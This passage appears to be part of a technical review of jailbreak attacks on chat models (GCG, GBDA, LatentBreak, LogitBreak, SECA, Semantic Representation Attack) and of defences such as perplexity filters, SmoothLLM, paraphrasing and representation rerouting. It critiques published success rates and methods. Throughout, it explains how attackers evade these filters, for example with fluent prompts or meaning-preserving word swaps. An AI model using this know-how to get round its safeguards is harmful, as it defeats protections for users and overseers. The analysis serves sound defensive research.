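The maximum window perplexity is 10,000, however much ordinary text surrounds the noise. The window has to move one token at a time because fixed blocks may split the noise, and a block containing "my cat lamp river" would score only 316.

A very short window flags every unusual name in a harmless prompt, while a long one averages the noisy suffix with ordinary text, so the suffix raises the perplexity less. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* judges each token separately, using its neighbours as context.

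### Setting the threshold

A defender can choose a threshold by scoring harmless prompts and deciding what share of them the filter may wrongly flag (the false-positive rate). With 600 harmless prompts and a rate of 0.5%, the threshold falls just below the three highest scores.

A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would then flag about 5,000 of them. If it also received 100 GCG attacks that day and the filter caught them all, 98% of the flagged prompts would still be harmless. Refusing all the flagged prompts might be acceptable if users can rephrase, but suspending accounts on this evidence would not be.

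The estimate is also imprecise, because it depends on three prompts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%, even if the service's users write prompts much like the 600 in the test. Real users also make typing errors, paste in code and switch languages, all of which tend to raise perplexity.

### The first filters

Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter in 2023, using each chat model to score its own input. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, so every plain request passed. At most 1% of the prompts with GCG suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed the windowed one, which used blocks of ten tokens.

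The filters also flagged ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of how well chat models follow instructions. Averaged over five models, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16% with Guanaco. AdvBench requests are short, tidy English sentences, so a threshold based on them was probably too low for more varied prompts. Jain and colleagues considered perplexity filtering too strict to use alone and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences.

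They also optimised GCG suffixes for low perplexity, to see whether the attack could evade the filter. As they gave perplexity more weight, the attack soon became less effective than sending the request without a suffix. They concluded that the optimiser could not achieve both goals, but one of their variants succeeded on 52% of requests before filtering, and 32% of its prompts passed the windowed filter. A filter tested only on ordinary GCG suffixes will therefore look stronger than it is against an attacker who knows about it.

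Alon and Kamfonas examined false alarms more closely by scoring about 175,000 harmless prompts. Some had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. These were often short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. One-word messages such as "yes" and "thanks" had no perplexity because GPT-2 had no earlier token from which to predict them.

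The best single perplexity threshold was about 1,000, and a small typo can push a sentence above it. According to *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" 1,045.

To reduce false alarms, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on two features, perplexity and length. A GCG prompt contains a full request and a long suffix, whereas harmless prompts with very high perplexity tend to be short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set, and its published scores imply about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 harmless prompts.

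That result is probably too good to hold in live use. The training and test attacks came from the same 67 requests and the same GCG settings, so they had similar lengths. Only 4% of the harmless prompts came from people chatting with a model. However, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found almost perfect separation between real users' queries and strings from a GCG-based method for marking models so that their owners can identify them.

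The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks. These were fluent, so their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary prompts.

### GCG and GBDA after filtering

Mura and colleagues ran a broader test in October 2025, with 159 standard HarmBench behaviours and 600 harmless prompts from three collections of instructions and conversations. Their filter used a sliding window of ten tokens and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The scoring model was a version of Llama-3-8B with representation rerouting, a defence explained below. The table gives success rates, as measured by HarmBench's trained judge, on ten models without special defences.

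| | Request alone | GBDA | GBDA, filtered | GCG | GCG, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 34.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 89.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 17.0% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 43.4% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 79.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% | 12.6% | 0.0% | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.3% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.7% | 0.0% |
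| Phi-3-mini | 9.4% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 8.8% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The perplexity filter stopped every successful GCG attack. On Vicuna-13B, an attacker would do better without the suffix, because the plain requests pass the filter and succeed 34.0% of the time. One request had a perplexity of 85 without a suffix, about 184,000 with a GBDA suffix and 324,000 with a GCG suffix.

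GBDA's 7.6% on Llama-3.2-3B is the only exception, and it probably does not show GBDA evading the filter. Filtered GBDA succeeds on 12 of the 159 behaviours, but the plain requests already succeed on 10. GBDA's prompts for this model average 19.5 tokens, compared with 16.5 for the plain requests, so most of the usual 20-token suffix seems to be missing. Another table in the paper also gives GBDA's average filtered success over the ten models as 0.0%, which is impossible if one of them scored 7.6%.

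For GCG and GBDA, the window adds little to a simple average because their suffixes make up about half of the prompt. It matters more for the Simple Adaptive Attack, which combines a suffix of about 25 tokens with a fixed template of about 500. Against Llama-2-7B, this attack succeeded 57.9% of the time with or without a whole-prompt filter. A ten-token window using the same scoring model reduced its success rate to zero.

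The choice of scoring model can matter as much as the window. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that perplexities from different language models are not comparable, so each scoring model needs its own threshold. Even with separate thresholds, Mura and colleagues found large differences between scoring models. GCG's average success rate over the ten models was about 40% before filtering. It fell to 0.1% or less with nine of the thirteen scoring models tested, but only to 30.7% with Gemma-7B. Perhaps Gemma gives a few harmless prompts extremely high scores, which would push the threshold above the scores of most suffixes.

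### Random edits

Suffixes are also fragile, which gives defenders another way to stop them. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) randomly changed 10% of the characters in each GCG suffix. The original suffixes worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2, but some kinds of edit reduced the success rate to below 1%.

Changing one character can split a token into several different ones, producing a string that GCG never tested. GCG selected its suffix as the best of many thousands of candidates, and most strings close to it are much less effective. Small errors do less damage to an ordinary request, because "write a poem about my cta" still shows what the user wants.

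SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and gets a reply to every copy. It edits the whole prompt because it does not know where a suffix might be. A judge marks each reply as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the replies on the majority side, with a tie counting as no jailbreak. If one altered copy defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$, the whole procedure defeats it with probability

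$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

Voting over several altered copies makes the more likely result even more likely. If each copy has a probability $\alpha$ of 0.8 of defeating the attack, a vote over ten copies defeats it 99.4% of the time. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, the vote defeats it only 15% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy.

To estimate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack always fails once $k$ of the suffix's characters have changed, and works until then. Their Llama 2 prompts averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix, so a suffix that fails after five changes will almost always fail. Real suffixes have no such sharp limit, and the guarantee does not cover an attack that tolerates more changes.

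Using two copies and random character replacement, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With eight or more copies, the rate fell below 1% on both. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack that optimised suffixes against a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones, but a poor stand-in could also explain that result.

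SmoothLLM multiplies the number of replies the service must generate, and its character edits can damage harmless prompts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 5% of the characters changed. To limit this damage, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes paraphrasing or summarising the copies instead of changing their characters.

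Robey and colleagues propose a variant that answers the original prompt whenever the vote detects no jailbreak. They report that this variant avoids the loss of quality and protects about as well. The second claim is hard to reconcile with their description. A GCG suffix usually fails on the altered copies, so the vote would detect no jailbreak and the model would answer the original prompt with the suffix intact.

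A simpler alternative is to rewrite the prompt once. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt, which usually removed the suffix. GCG's success on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for plain requests. However, paraphrasing harmless instructions lowered the quality of replies by 10 to 15%. They also tried splitting tokens into smaller pieces without changing the text. This reduced GCG's success on Vicuna only to 52% and raised the success of plain requests from 6% to 11%. Refusal training seems to depend partly on the usual tokens, so a defence that disturbs the input can weaken refusals as well as attacks.

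### Representation rerouting

Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, changes the model instead of the prompt. It trains the model so that when the internal representations behind harmful output arise, the reply stops or becomes garbled. R2D2 instead trains the model to refuse.

Mura and colleagues found that, before any filtering, GCG and GBDA each succeeded on 0.6% of requests (one in 159) to a rerouted Mistral-7B and on none to a rerouted Llama-3-8B. The Mistral result is more informative because both attacks succeeded 79.9% of the time on the ordinary Mistral-7B. They rarely succeeded on the ordinary Llama-3-8B, so rerouting could not reduce their success rates much. The Simple Adaptive Attack is a better test of rerouting on that model, where its success rate fell from 91.2% to zero.

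Rerouting may work so well because GCG and GBDA optimise only the opening of the reply. A suffix might still make the model write "Sure, here is", but the model would break down when it reached the harmful content. An attack that optimised for the whole reply might do better. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) notes that stronger attacks, which optimise embeddings separately for each input, break this defence. Those attacks need white-box access.

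Rerouting also seems to change how a model scores text. The windowed filter left AutoDAN's average success at 25.9% when ordinary Llama-3-8B scored the prompts, and at zero when the rerouted version did. AutoDAN's prompts are long and mostly fluent, so the filter that Mura and colleagues chose, which uses the rerouted model, may detect features of jailbreaks as well as unlikely words.

### The same defences against fluent prompts

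An attacker does not have to use a noisy suffix. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six input-level defences with 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources. The prompts used devices such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, and targeted six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Phi-4.

The perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records, but these repeat the same 100 prompts across six models and five thresholds, so they are far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. The audit also did not test whether the filter's settings could catch GCG suffixes. Still, the prompts had no higher perplexity than harmless text, and the result is consistent with Alon and Kamfonas's detector missing 23 handwritten jailbreaks.

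SmoothLLM did not help either. The average success rate was 13.33% (80 of 600 attempts) without a defence and 15.17% (91 of 600) with SmoothLLM. Changing a few letters leaves a role-play scenario intact, so most altered copies still contain the same attack. Even without a defence, four of the six models refused every prompt, and nearly all the successes came from Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

On Phi-4, attack success rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the random errors weaken refusals in a model that was already close to complying. The splitting experiment by Jain and colleagues makes this plausible, but the rise may also be partly noise. Another defence in the audit, erase-and-check, deletes text from the end of a prompt and blocks the prompt if a safety filter objects to any shortened version. It can only block attacks, yet success on DeepSeek-R1 was 0% without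 it and 11% with it. That increase must come from variation between runs or from errors by the judge.

The other defences did little better. Erase-and-check left average attack success at 13.16% whether it deleted 10% or 50% of the prompt, because these prompts have no separate suffix to remove. Semantic smoothing raised it to 16.00%, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the harmful request. A defence that hides some words and has the model fill them in gave the lowest average, 10.66%, but success on Phi-4 rose to 36%. The sixth defence monitored conversations that spread a request over four turns, and it flagged only 12% of the successful attacks.

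The attacker in the audit did not know which defence was in place and did not adapt to it, so a determined attacker could do better. Apart from false alarms by the conversation monitor, the audit did not measure how often the defences block harmless prompts.

PAIR and TAP write fluent prompts, but these can contain short stretches of unusual wording that trigger a filter. In tests by Mura and colleagues, the windowed filter cut PAIR's success on Vicuna-13B from 66.0% to 18.9% and TAP's from 70.0% to 14.5%, both below the 34.0% success rate of plain requests. Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success on Vicuna and GPT-4. But the audit's prompts had neither the unusual wording nor the fragility that these defences depend on.

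## Logit guidance under a meaning constraint

Perplexity filters and defenses that randomly edit the prompt do little against fluent jailbreaks. BERT-Attack had already used logits to choose readable word swaps, but it only targeted classifiers, and its swaps often changed the meaning. In October 2025, Mura and colleagues tried a similar approach on chat models, and their search also checked that the meaning was preserved.

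LogitBreak and LatentBreak both replace words inside a harmful request and discard any replacement that changes what the request asks for. LogitBreak chooses replacements using the logits of the affirmative target, while LatentBreak uses the attacked model's internal representation of the request.

### One search, two signals

Both attacks go through the request word by word. For each word, a language model suggests alternatives that fit the sentence. The attack keeps an alternative only if it improves the guiding score and a judge confirms that the new version has the same intent as the original. In the main tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini both suggests the words and judges the intent.

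After each pass through the request, the target model answers the current version. Another judge checks whether the answer fulfils the original request, so an answer to a request that has lost its meaning should not count. The search ends when this judge accepts an answer, or after 30 passes.

LogitBreak's score is GCG's loss on the affirmative target, averaged over the target's tokens. LatentBreak never looks at the reply's probabilities while choosing words. As a model processes a prompt, it turns the text into a series of vectors, and harmful and harmless prompts tend to end up in different regions. If $z(p)$ is one such vector for prompt $p$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of harmless prompts, LatentBreak computes

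$$\mu = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{h \in \mathcal{D}} z(h), \qquad d(p) = \lVert z(p) - \mu \rVert_2$$

and keeps replacements that reduce $d$, the distance from the average harmless prompt. This takes white-box access, while LogitBreak needs only token probabilities.

Suppose again that a model refuses to write poems about cats, and the request is "Write a poem about my cat". The numbers in this table are invented.

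| Version | Loss on "Sure thing" | Distance from harmless prompts | Same intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 10.0 | |
| "poem" becomes "verse" | 5.7 | 10.4 | Yes |
| "cat" becomes "kitty" | 6.2 | 8.1 | Yes |
| "cat" becomes "dog" | 1.2 | 2.0 | No |

LogitBreak would accept "verse" and reject "kitty", and LatentBreak would do the opposite. Both scores favour "dog" by a wide margin, and only the intent judge rejects it.

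### Results on 50 requests

Mura and colleagues ran both attacks against seven models on 50 AdvBench behaviours and scored the replies with HarmBench's trained judge. The last column gives the difference between the two attacks in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published rates.

| | Request alone | LogitBreak | LatentBreak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
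| Gemma-7B | 6% | 8% | 54% | 46 (29 to 60) |
| Phi-3-mini | 0% | 10% | 54% | 44 (26 to 58) |
| Vicuna-13B | 24% | 30% | 72% | 42 (23 to 57) |
| Mistral-7B | 14% | 24% | 58% | 34 (15 to 50) |
| Qwen-7B | 20% | 50% | 80% | 30 (11 to 46) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 16 (6 to 29) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 6% | 6 (−2 to 16) |

LatentBreak's lead is larger than sampling error on every model except Llama-2-7B, where it succeeded on three requests and LogitBreak on none. If the two attacks were equally good, all three differences would favour the same attack a quarter of the time. The intervals for the other models exclude zero but are too wide to show, for example, that the advantage is larger on Gemma than on Qwen.

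Both attacks were tested on the same 50 requests, but the intervals are calculated as if each had its own set. The paper does not report how often both attacks succeeded on the same request, but this matters little for the conclusion. Even with the smallest overlap the Qwen rates allow, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

LogitBreak adds little to the plain request. Over all seven models, the plain requests succeeded 32 times out of 350, LogitBreak 61 times and LatentBreak 170 times. Qwen accounts for more than half of LogitBreak's gain. LogitBreak had one more success than the plain requests on Gemma and three more on Vicuna, which could easily be luck. It also had up to 30 attempts at each request, while the plain request had one, so some of the gain may come from trying several wordings.

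Mura and colleagues don't report a version that accepts random synonyms subject only to the intent check, which would have measured that effect. Their experiment therefore shows that the internal representation guides this search better than the logits do, but not how much either improves on random substitution.

LatentBreak had an advantage in the comparison because Mura and colleagues chose which of each model's internal vectors to use partly by success rate on 50 AdvBench behaviours, apparently the same 50 used in the comparison. LogitBreak has no equivalent setting, and they mention no attempt to tune its target phrase. If about 30 vectors were equally good, picking the best on so few requests could raise LatentBreak's measured success rate by as much as 14 points through luck. The real effect is probably smaller, because neighbouring vectors in a model are similar. LatentBreak also did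 at least as well on HarmBench, so the choice of vector seems to carry over to other requests.

### Why the logits may be a poor guide here

Mura and colleagues do not test why LogitBreak does so badly. One likely reason is that synonyms have little influence over how a reply begins. A suffix can contain almost any text, including something close to an instruction to start with "Sure", which a synonym for a word in the request cannot provide. If a synonym raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.001 to 0.01, the loss on that token falls from 6.9 to 4.6, but the model still refuses.

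LatentBreak's explanation is also incomplete. It holds that a request is less likely to trigger a refusal if its representation is closer to those of harmless prompts. But when Mura and colleagues plotted the representations for Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, successful GCG prompts had moved into tight clusters near the harmless ones, while LatentBreak's had hardly moved. Yet LatentBreak succeeded about as often as GCG on both models. The plots reduce very long vectors to two dimensions, so they could hide movement that affects refusal. The distance may also mainly help the search find milder wording, which then prevents the refusal.

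### What the comparison leaves out

The attacks differ in two ways, the signal they follow and the edits they may make, which gives four combinations.

| | Tokens added freely, request unchanged | Words replaced, intent checked |
|---|---|---|
| **Logits of the affirmative target** | GCG, GBDA | LogitBreak |
| **Internal representation** | Almost untested | LatentBreak |

The right-hand column is a fair comparison of signals because the rest of the search is the same. In the top row, GCG and LogitBreak differ in search method and budget as well as in their edits, and Mura and colleagues tested GCG on HarmBench requests and LogitBreak on AdvBench, so the row is not a fair comparison of edits.

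Almost no one has tested an attack that can add any tokens and chooses them by the internal representation. Mura and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on Mistral-7B. They put random tokens in front of 50 AdvBench requests, kept the ones that brought the representation closer to the harmless prompts, and found that longer additions worked more often. They did not compare this with choosing the same kind of addition by logits, so it is unknown whether the internal representation is a better guide in general or only when the attack is limited to synonyms.

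BERT-Attack belongs in the same cell as LogitBreak, but Mura and colleagues did not run it. LogitBreak is a related attack that takes words in order instead of ranking them by importance, gets its suggestions from a chat model instead of BERT, makes repeated passes, and uses an intent judge instead of a sentence-similarity threshold. Its low scores are therefore not a precise measure of how BERT-Attack would perform. BERT's poor suggestions would probably have hurt BERT-Attack, though an intent judge would have caught some of the bad swaps.

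LatentBreak's average success rate over the seven models fell from 48.6% to 38.6% when ModernBERT, a newer model of BERT's type, supplied the words. LogitBreak averaged 17.4%, presumably with GPT-4o-mini's better suggestions. The guiding signal seems to matter more than the source of the words. No version of LogitBreak used ModernBERT, though that combination would have been the closest to BERT-Attack.

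### Where constrained rewriting loses

LatentBreak was also included in the larger test on 159 HarmBench behaviours that produced the filtered scores for GCG and GBDA. The "windowed" column uses the filter that stopped every successful GCG attack. The "average" column uses a simpler filter, in which the target model scores the whole prompt.

| | GCG, unfiltered | LatentBreak, unfiltered | LatentBreak, windowed | LatentBreak, average |
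|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 89.9% | 74.8% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 79.9% | 75.5% | 71.1% | 64.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 79.3% | 87.4% | 83.7% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% | 54.7% | 54.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.9% | 33.3% | 27.7% | 22.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.7% | 10.7% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25.2% | 61.6% | 57.9% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 13.8% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.9% | 28.3% | 23.9% | 10.7% |
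| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 9.4% | 10.7% |

Before filtering, GCG clearly outperformed LatentBreak on Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, while its leads on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B were within sampling error. Average success rates over the ten models were 39.9% for GCG, 49.7% for LatentBreak, and 69.8% for the Simple Adaptive Attack, which uses a long template and suffix. Preserving the meaning of the request therefore seems to lower the success rate somewhat when prompts aren't filtered.

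PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the whole request, also beat LatentBreak on R2D2, the model trained against GCG. PAIR succeeded on 57.2% of requests and TAP on 78.6%, compared with 22.0% for LatentBreak. With the windowed filter, all three succeeded on about 20%.

LatentBreak's prompts are readable, but its replacements make the text less predictable. In one example, the highest perplexity of any ten-token stretch rose from 85 to 127, far below the hundreds of thousands that GBDA and GCG reached on the same request.

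The average filter weakened the attack more than the windowed one did, probably because the attacked prompts are short. Later words in a long text are easier to predict, so long harmless prompts have low averages and lower the threshold. One unusual synonym can then easily put a 20-token request over it. Long harmless prompts are also more likely to contain an odd stretch, which raises the windowed filter's threshold.

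The extreme case is Gemma-7B, where the filter cut LatentBreak's success rate from 59.8% to zero. It also cut the success rate of plain requests from 8.8% to zero, so the replacements cannot be the only cause. Yet it let through every successful prompt from the Simple Adaptive Attack and AutoDAN, which average about 490 and 620 tokens on this model. With Gemma as the scoring model, the filter seems to separate prompts mainly by length. When Gemma scored ten-token windows instead, LatentBreak still succeeded 58.5% of the time. The drop to zero is therefore not enough to conclude that average perplexity detects this kind of attack.

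### Reused scores and repeated judging

The comparison with GCG is less consistent than it appears in the table, because the GCG results come from two sources. Mura and colleagues took the results for Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B, Qwen-7B and R2D2 from HarmBench's published data, and ran GCG with its default settings on the other nine models. GCG beat LatentBreak on two of the four models with reused results and on two of the nine where they ran it.

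The nine include newer and better-defended models, which may explain the difference. But some of the new GCG results look low. GCG scored 1.9% here on Llama-3-8B, but 25% or more in the tests by Turbal and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. Those tests suggest that a better-tuned GCG would match LatentBreak on that model, but they don't prove that the 1.9% is wrong, because they used different requests and judges.

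LatentBreak's own result on Llama-3-8B is uncertain too. The main table gives 28.3%, but another table in the paper, which averages over three random seeds, gives 19.5%. For Phi-3-mini, the two figures are 61.6% and 49.1%. The second table reports a standard deviation of zero for nearly every LatentBreak result. Three fresh searches would be unlikely to succeed on exactly the same number of requests, so the repetitions probably rescored existing prompts. LatentBreak's run-to-run variation is therefore unknown.

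Repeated judging favours LatentBreak over GCG more directly. LatentBreak has up to 30 answers judged per request and stops at the first success, while GCG submits one final suffix. The same judge also appears to both end the search and produce the final score, which HarmBench's rules forbid. If it wrongly accepted 1% of failed answers, and the answers were independent, 30 attempts would produce a false success on 26% of requests.

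LogitBreak follows the same stopping rule as LatentBreak but scored zero on both Llama models and 8% on Gemma, so repeated mistakes by the judge cannot alone explain LatentBreak's 54% on Gemma. Mura and colleagues also rescored Llama-2-7B's HarmBench replies with GPT-4, which changed LatentBreak's score from 10.7% to 12.0% and GCG's from 32.7% to 32.3%.

Extra attempts can also produce real successes, as they did for RAILS. They would probably help GCG too, especially on Llama-2-7B, where GCG already has a clear lead.

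### Drift in intent

An intent judge replaces the sentence-similarity score that let antonyms through in BERT-Attack. It compares every new version with the original request rather than the previous version, so small changes cannot add up unnoticed. Its instructions also specifically mention added negations, which similarity scores tend to miss.

The same instructions are also lenient in telling the judge to accept a change if it can reasonably argue that both versions would lead to similar outcomes, and to reject it only if the goals clearly differ. Mura and colleagues report no human check of its decisions. The search can also exploit the judge's errors, because it tries many replacements and keeps those that both improve the score and pass. Drift in meaning is a particular risk for LatentBreak, since making a request less harmful is an easy way to bring it closer to harmless prompts.

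Some of the published examples replace a few words with close synonyms and clearly keep the same meaning. In another, the word for forgery disappears from a request about a medical document, and the model responds by listing what such a document normally contains. The new version keeps a phrase about not getting caught, so the judge had some reason to accept it, but the answer gives little help with forgery.

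LatentBreak's lead over LogitBreak is more sensitive to meaning drift on Qwen than on Gemma. If a third of LatentBreak's successes had lost the original intent and none of LogitBreak's had, LatentBreak's success rate on Gemma would fall from 54% to 36%, still far above LogitBreak's 8%. On Qwen it would fall from 80% to about 53%, only slightly above LogitBreak's 50%.

### SECA: wrong answers instead of jailbreaks

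*SECA* (Semantically Equivalent and Coherent Attacks; Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also combines logit guidance with a strict check on meaning and reports much better results than LogitBreak, but it has a different aim. It rephrases multiple-choice questions to make a model pick a wrong option and defend it with false claims. For example, it might rephrase "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" as a question about which number gives 24 when doubled.

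The search solves

$$\max_{x}\; \log P(y^\star \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{SE}(x, x_0) = 1$$

where $x_0$ is the original question, $y^\star$ is the letter of a wrong option, and SE is 1 if a language model judges the two questions equivalent. To pass, the new question must entail the old one and be entailed by it, add and omit nothing essential, keep the meaning and have the same correct answer. One model proposes whole rephrasings. SECA picks out those that make the wrong letter more likely than its best version so far, sends them to the equivalence checker and builds on the best that pass.

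The test used 347 questions for which every target model gave the correct letter the highest probability. Each attack had 30 tries per question and counted as successful on that question if at least one try succeeded.

| | Original question | SECA | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% | 0.6% |

The original questions score surprisingly high because of the 30 tries. If every question had the same chance of a wrong answer, 2.2% per try would be enough to produce the 48.2%. SECA also raised the rate by at least 20 points in most subjects on GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano, where the original questions mostly scored below 10%.

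GCG's results are hard to accept as a fair baseline. It did worse than no attack. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the meaningless starting suffix, which they say lowered the probability of the wrong letter so far that the search never recovered. But in GCG's original tests, it usually made Vicuna reproduce whole strings exactly. If it could not raise the probability of a single letter in this comparison, it may have been run with too few steps or unsuitable settings.

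SECA's reported equivalence error of zero is also less informative than it looks. It is nearly guaranteed, because the same checker measures the error and decides which questions the search may keep. Human annotation is a better test of equivalence. Of the pairs the checker accepted, one annotator accepted 77.4% and the other 67.7%. Neither accepted any pair the checker had rejected. The published scores are consistent with a sample of only 52 pairs, of which the checker accepted 31.

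If only 67.7% of SECA's successes were valid, its success rate would be about 25% on Qwen-2.5-7B, still well above the rate for the original questions, and 55% on Llama-3-8B, below the original questions' 63.5%. This adjustment may be too harsh, because a rephrased question can add a detail without changing the correct answer, and a model that answers it wrongly has still made a mistake. But even a checker with five explicit conditions accepted many pairs that people rejected, which is a reason to doubt LatentBreak's more lenient judge.

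SECA shows that logits can guide a search under a meaning constraint, but its task is much closer to BERT-Attack's than to LogitBreak's. Its target is one of four letters, and success mostly means producing the wrong letter. A jailbreak has to overcome the model's training to refuse, and the affirmative opening is only a proxy for the harmful answer. SECA also rewrites whole sentences, so it has more freedom than an attack that swaps single words. It has no version guided by internal representations, so it cannot show whether they are a better signal than logits.

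### Semantic Representation Attack: fluent additions without an intent check

In *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that an attack should accept any harmful reply instead of aiming for one fixed opening. The "semantic representation" is the meaning shared by many possible replies, such as "I can provide" and "Here, I'll give". The attack does not follow a model's internal representation.

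Their method leaves the request unchanged and adds a short, fluent text after it. It builds this text token by token, considering only tokens with a probability above $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a chosen limit. Since probabilities sum to 1, fewer than $\tau$ tokens can qualify at each step. With $\tau = 4$, each token needs a probability above 0.25, so at most three qualify. The search stops when it finds a sufficiently probable reply that a judge rates as harmful. The method belongs with GCG in the two-by-two table because it adds tokens and uses the model's output probabilities, but unlike GCG, it requires the added text to be fluent.

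The paper uses a theorem to explain why fluent prompts should make many equivalent replies likely. According to the theorem, if one harmful reply has a probability above $\delta$, an equivalent reply has a probability above $\delta/(D + \epsilon)$, where $D$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The proof first derives the bound $\delta/e^{D+\epsilon}$, then replaces $e^{D+\epsilon}$ with $1 + D + \epsilon$ and drops the 1. That last step is invalid. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $D + \epsilon = 0.05$, the first bound is 0.095, but the final bound is 2, which no probability can exceed. The first bound is correct, but it follows from the definition of $D$ and does not depend on the prompt being fluent. Any support for the method therefore has to come from the experiments.

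The 2025 version averaged 89.41% across 18 open models on HarmBench's standard and contextual requests, and reached 100% on 11 of the models. On Llama 2 7B, it scored 30.33%, while GCG scored 46.25%. GCG's figure is the plain average of HarmBench's published rates for the two kinds of request. Counting all 300 requests equally, as Lian and colleagues seem to have done for their own method, would lower GCG's figure to about 42%, which is still higher than their method's score.

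Repeated judging is a much bigger problem here than for LatentBreak. The search could examine up to 25,000 candidates per request, and it recognised successes with HarmBench's trained judge, which HarmBench's protocol also uses for the final scoring. If that judge wrongly accepted one failed reply in 10,000, and the errors were independent, a search through 25,000 failed replies would produce at least one false success 92% of the time. Most successful searches ended much sooner, but a 100% success rate measured this way is weak evidence that every reply was harmful.

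*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 26 open models and reached an average success rate of 99.71%. The main change was to guide the search with token probabilities from a stand-in model, Vicuna 7B, instead of the target. This raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B from 30.33% to nearly 100%, with a tenth of the original search budget. It is unclear from the published algorithm which model's replies the judge evaluates during the search. If it evaluates the target's, much of the success may come from trying many fluent additions until one works.

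Another result suggests that the exact wording matters little. On 100 requests, the attack succeeded 92% of the time without a defence and 96 to 100% of the time with the SmoothLLM defence, which randomly changes characters. Lian and colleagues suggest that the altered text falls outside what refusal training covered, which would fit the rise Pratap and colleagues saw on Phi-4.

The successful additions averaged fewer than three tokens on the ten models for which the 2026 paper gives lengths. An addition this short leaves the request readable but can still change its meaning, and neither version of the method checks for such a change. In one published example, the request is for a false claim about smoking, with an added instruction to be sarcastic. Llama 3.1 8B then writes a piece mocking the claim, which the paper presents as a successful attack. An intent judge might well have rejected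 the edited request.

The method was less successful on commercial models. Its success rate was 46.67% on GPT-4.1, compared with 43.33% for TAP and 16.33% for the plain requests. On GPT-5 it reached 18.67%, while TAP, PAIR and the plain requests all scored zero. An external content filter intercepted some replies, so these rates measure the model and the filter together.

The improvement from a stand-in model and LogitBreak's failure both suggest that, when a target model has strong refusal training, its own output probabilities can be a poor guide to which edits will work. But the stand-in model also supplied output probabilities, not an internal representation, and the attack did not have to preserve intent. So neither SECA nor Semantic Representation Attack confirms or contradicts LatentBreak's advantage over LogitBreak, and the evidence for that advantage is still one experiment with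 50 requests.
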